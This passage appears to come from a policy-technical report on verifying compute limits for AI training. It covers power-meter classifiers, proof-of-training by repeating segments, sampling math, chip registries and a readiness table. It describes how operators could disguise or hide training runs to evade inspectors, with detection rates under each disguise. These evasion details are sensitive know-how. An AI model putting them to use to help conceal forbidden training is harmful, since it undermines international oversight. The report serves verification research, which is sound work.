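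Even at 98.2% accuracy, the classifier would produce many false alarms on a large cluster. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were secretly used for training and the rest for permitted work, inspectors would get about 99 correct alarms and about 300 false ones, and they would need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Measuring power from outside

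Inspectors who clamp their own sensor around a power cable don't have to trust the chip or its owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with one H200 chip, recording its current in 930 five-second samples while it trained 17 language models, ran the finished models (inference) and performed 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier told the three kinds of work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data.

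They then disguised the training in four ways. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on the others still caught at least 99% of the samples. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule for a telltale dip in the current. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

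*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested the opposite approach. Its detector learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else, so nobody had to guess how a violator might disguise training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

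This detector depends on a good recording of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted task, the alarm will be on almost constantly whenever the chip performs it, so they will notice their mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector may later miss hidden training, with no false alarms to alert the inspectors. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training runs of their own. These runs need to be well hidden, because a detector that catches obvious training can still miss hidden training.

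An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. An unplanned repair test could cause one, so inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, much as they do when a material balance doesn't close. The experiment also used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training. In tests on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that one arithmetic operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format.

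They calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a simpler format that runs faster. This is an upper limit that a real violator may not be able to reach. In their trial, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

The limit falls to 5.9% if inspectors can also repeat the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, and if the hidden work and the chip's background power use stay within certain bounds. No method for checking the clock speed is ready for use, and Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole data centre. If the 5.9% limit applied to the invented cluster, the operator could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, nearly five times the number used to train GPT-3.

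A power meter on a whole building would be much easier to install than one on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, which gives the building's power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

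A test that checks each five-minute period at a 1% false-alarm rate would set off about three alarms a day in a building doing only permitted inference. The study therefore also tested a rule that combines a day's readings and aims for a false alarm on only one day in a thousand. Only one of eight disguises regularly defeated the five-minute test, and its strongest form hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Even then, the daily rule caught 87% of the runs. In a small training experiment, that disguise also required 93% more computing to produce an equally good model.

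These results come from simulated power readings, because measurements from real data centres are proprietary. Other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false alarms. Data centres may also install equipment that smooths their power demand to protect the grid, and inspectors would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

Outside measurements are best at exposing omitted jobs. They are less useful for detecting misdescribed jobs, except when the operator labels training as something else. They can reveal undeclared chips only if those chips share a metered cable. At 600 watts each, 1,000 busy H100s would add 0.6 megawatts to the 6 megawatts that the 10,000 declared chips use at full load. A building's meter would easily register the increase, but not if the extra chips were in another building.

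Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could reveal more about the work than power measurements do, but none of these experiments tested them. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems: building suitable taps, and proving from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only its declared jobs.

### Repeating parts of a training run

Inspectors can test whether a training job matched its log by rerunning parts of the job from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the results. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer has to save the checkpoints and record the data used between them.

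A checkpoint for this purpose must contain the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer state holds running averages of recent adjustments to the weights, which affect the size of the next adjustment. *OVIG* (2026) therefore includes it in each checkpoint, so that the verifier can resume training from exactly where the developer was.

The developer deposits hashes of its checkpoints before the inspectors randomly choose which segments to repeat. A developer that knew the choice in advance could run those segments honestly and invent the rest.

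Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. Each random draw has a 1 − f chance of picking a true one, so the chance that s draws all pick true ones is (1 − f) multiplied by itself s times. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

> chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − f)^s

The number of checks depends heavily on how much of the run is false:

| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of a catch | Chance of a catch with 59 checks |
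| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

The number of segments inspectors need to check hardly depends on the run's length, as long as the run has many more segments than they check. The earlier example's 500,000-step training log would divide into 5,000 segments of 100 steps. Repeating 59 of them would take about 1.2% of the original computing. For a job of 2 million chip-hours, that is about 24,000 chip-hours, or 33 chips running for a month.

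The sampling is unlikely to catch small changes. A developer might need only a few segments at the end of an otherwise honest training run to teach the model something forbidden. If five of 5,000 segments were false, inspectors who checked 59 at random would miss all five about 94% of the time. They could reasonably check the last part of the run more closely and sample the rest.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false segment. This is difficult because even honestly logged training doesn't repeat exactly. Chips round off each result, and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. If a chip keeps only seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if it adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the previous result,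 so small differences can grow.

Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance for such differences by repeating segments of the verifier's own run, and they measure each difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to catch false segments. Shorter segments leave less time for differences to grow, but they require more checkpoints. At a terabyte each, 5,000 checkpoints would take up five petabytes.

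*Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle a dispute between two parties who ran the same training and got different results. A referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first pair that differs, and the parties rerun only the stretch just before it, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this process until the referee finds the single step where the runs diverged. If they save 100 checkpoints in each round, the extra work is about 1% of the run. But a hash changes completely if one digit differs, so the method works only if honest runs match exactly.

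Whatever the tolerance, this test cannot find an omitted job, because inspectors draw segments only from the jobs that the operator declared. All 59 segments could match while other chips trained an undeclared model. The test works best together with a power meter. Repeating the declared work shows how much energy it should have used, and comparing that with the meter reading helps inspectors estimate the most undeclared work that could have taken place. Baker and colleagues combine the two in one of their six layers of verification.

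### Results so far

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. According to Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), the method relies on a language model's tendency to memorize recent training examples unusually well for a while. A checkpoint can therefore indicate roughly which data the model was just trained on, and the developer can save fewer checkpoints. Liu and Sharma caution that the method is poor at detecting undeclared data that the developer has added to the declared set.

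Researchers later defeated some of the early proof-of-training schemes at less cost than honest training.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a newer version on 2,700 training runs, including runs with corrupted training, mislabelled data and fabricated results. The system combined a statistical check for anomalies in the training record with a second check that repeated random segments of the training. On three types of small model, it achieved F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where F1 combines the share of cheats caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. It rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

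The statistical check couldn't distinguish fabricated runs from genuine ones when the fabricated record contained statistics copied from real training. Only the repeated segments exposed them. A plausible loss curve in a training log is therefore not proof that the training happened.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again, mostly because the verifier first trained a reference model. That would be infeasible for a leading AI model, but repeating the segments alone took less than 1.5 seconds per run. The tested models had at most 500,000 parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 800,000 times that size. The tests therefore support the sampling formula but show little about how well the comparison would work on a model that large.

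Liu and Sharma tested their system under more realistic conditions, on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, some spread over several machines. The system adds each training step to a signed record that nobody can edit unnoticed, and it repeats randomly chosen steps. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If training Llama 3.1 405B also took 19% longer, that would add almost 6 million chip-hours.

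The practical version of the system relies on a program that signs the record on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program, which they call an engineering assumption. It may be reasonable for their main purpose of checking claims in research papers. But a government hiding a forbidden training run would have far more money and skill to break the program, so an international inspectorate would probably want it to run on hardware that both sides trust.

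For sensitive models, Scher and Thiergart propose repeating segments of the computation in a data centre that both sides trust. None of these experiments has shown that the method works on a leading AI model when the inspectors come from a rival state and the operator is determined to deceive them.

### Finding undeclared chips

Inspectors can count the chips they are shown, but they need a list from someone other than the owner to find out whether there are more elsewhere. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global chip registry, along with checks on where the chips are after the sale. If the maker's records show that it delivered 11,000 H100s and the owner lists only 10,000, the owner has to account for the other 1,000.

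The owner might instead list all 11,000 and falsely state that all of them are in the declared building. Inspectors could draw serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. With 1,000 of the 11,000 missing, 59 draws would have a 99.6% chance of including at least one missing chip. Staff would need to prevent a chip from getting a false serial number, which is another use for a signed identity.

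A registry can't reveal chips that never entered it, such as smuggled ones or those from a factory that a government keeps secret. Baker and colleagues would also use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. These methods already exist and could expose any of the three falsehoods. Their success is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

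A larger hidden site would work faster but be harder to conceal. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a violator would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁵ operations, and the chips would draw only 0.6 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could use. With 100,000, the violator would need about three days, but the chips alone would draw 60 megawatts, and many more people would probably know about the site.

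### Which safeguards are ready

In the table, "works now" means inspectors could use the safeguard with existing tools if an agreement gave them access. "Prototype" means it has worked in small experiments or simulations. "Proposed" means there is no working version suitable for inspections yet.

| Safeguard | Misdescribed job | Omitted job | Undeclared chips | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
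| Hash-chained log deposited with an outsider | Exposes later relabelling only | Exposes later deletion only | No help | Works now |
| Signed chip counters | Little help | Good evidence for chips in the inventory | No help | Proposed |
| Attestation of software | Helps if inspectors understand the software | Helps for chips in the inventory | No help | Secure boot works now; attested monitoring is proposed |
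| Power sensor on each chip | Can tell training from inference | Good evidence for metered chips | No help | Prototype, tested on single chips |
| Power meter on the building | Can detect training declared as inference | Can detect large training runs | Helps if they share the supply | Prototype, tested in simulation |
| Network taps | Could check the work itself | Could expose undeclared traffic | Helps only if they use the tapped network | Proposed |
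| Repeated training segments | Good evidence | No help | No help | Prototype, tested up to 2 billion parameters |
| Counting chips and checking serial numbers | No help | No help | Finds extra chips on site, or missing ones if the maker shares its records | Works now |
| Global chip registry | No help | No help | Good evidence for registered chips | Proposed |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | May help | May help | May help | Works now, with uncertain results |
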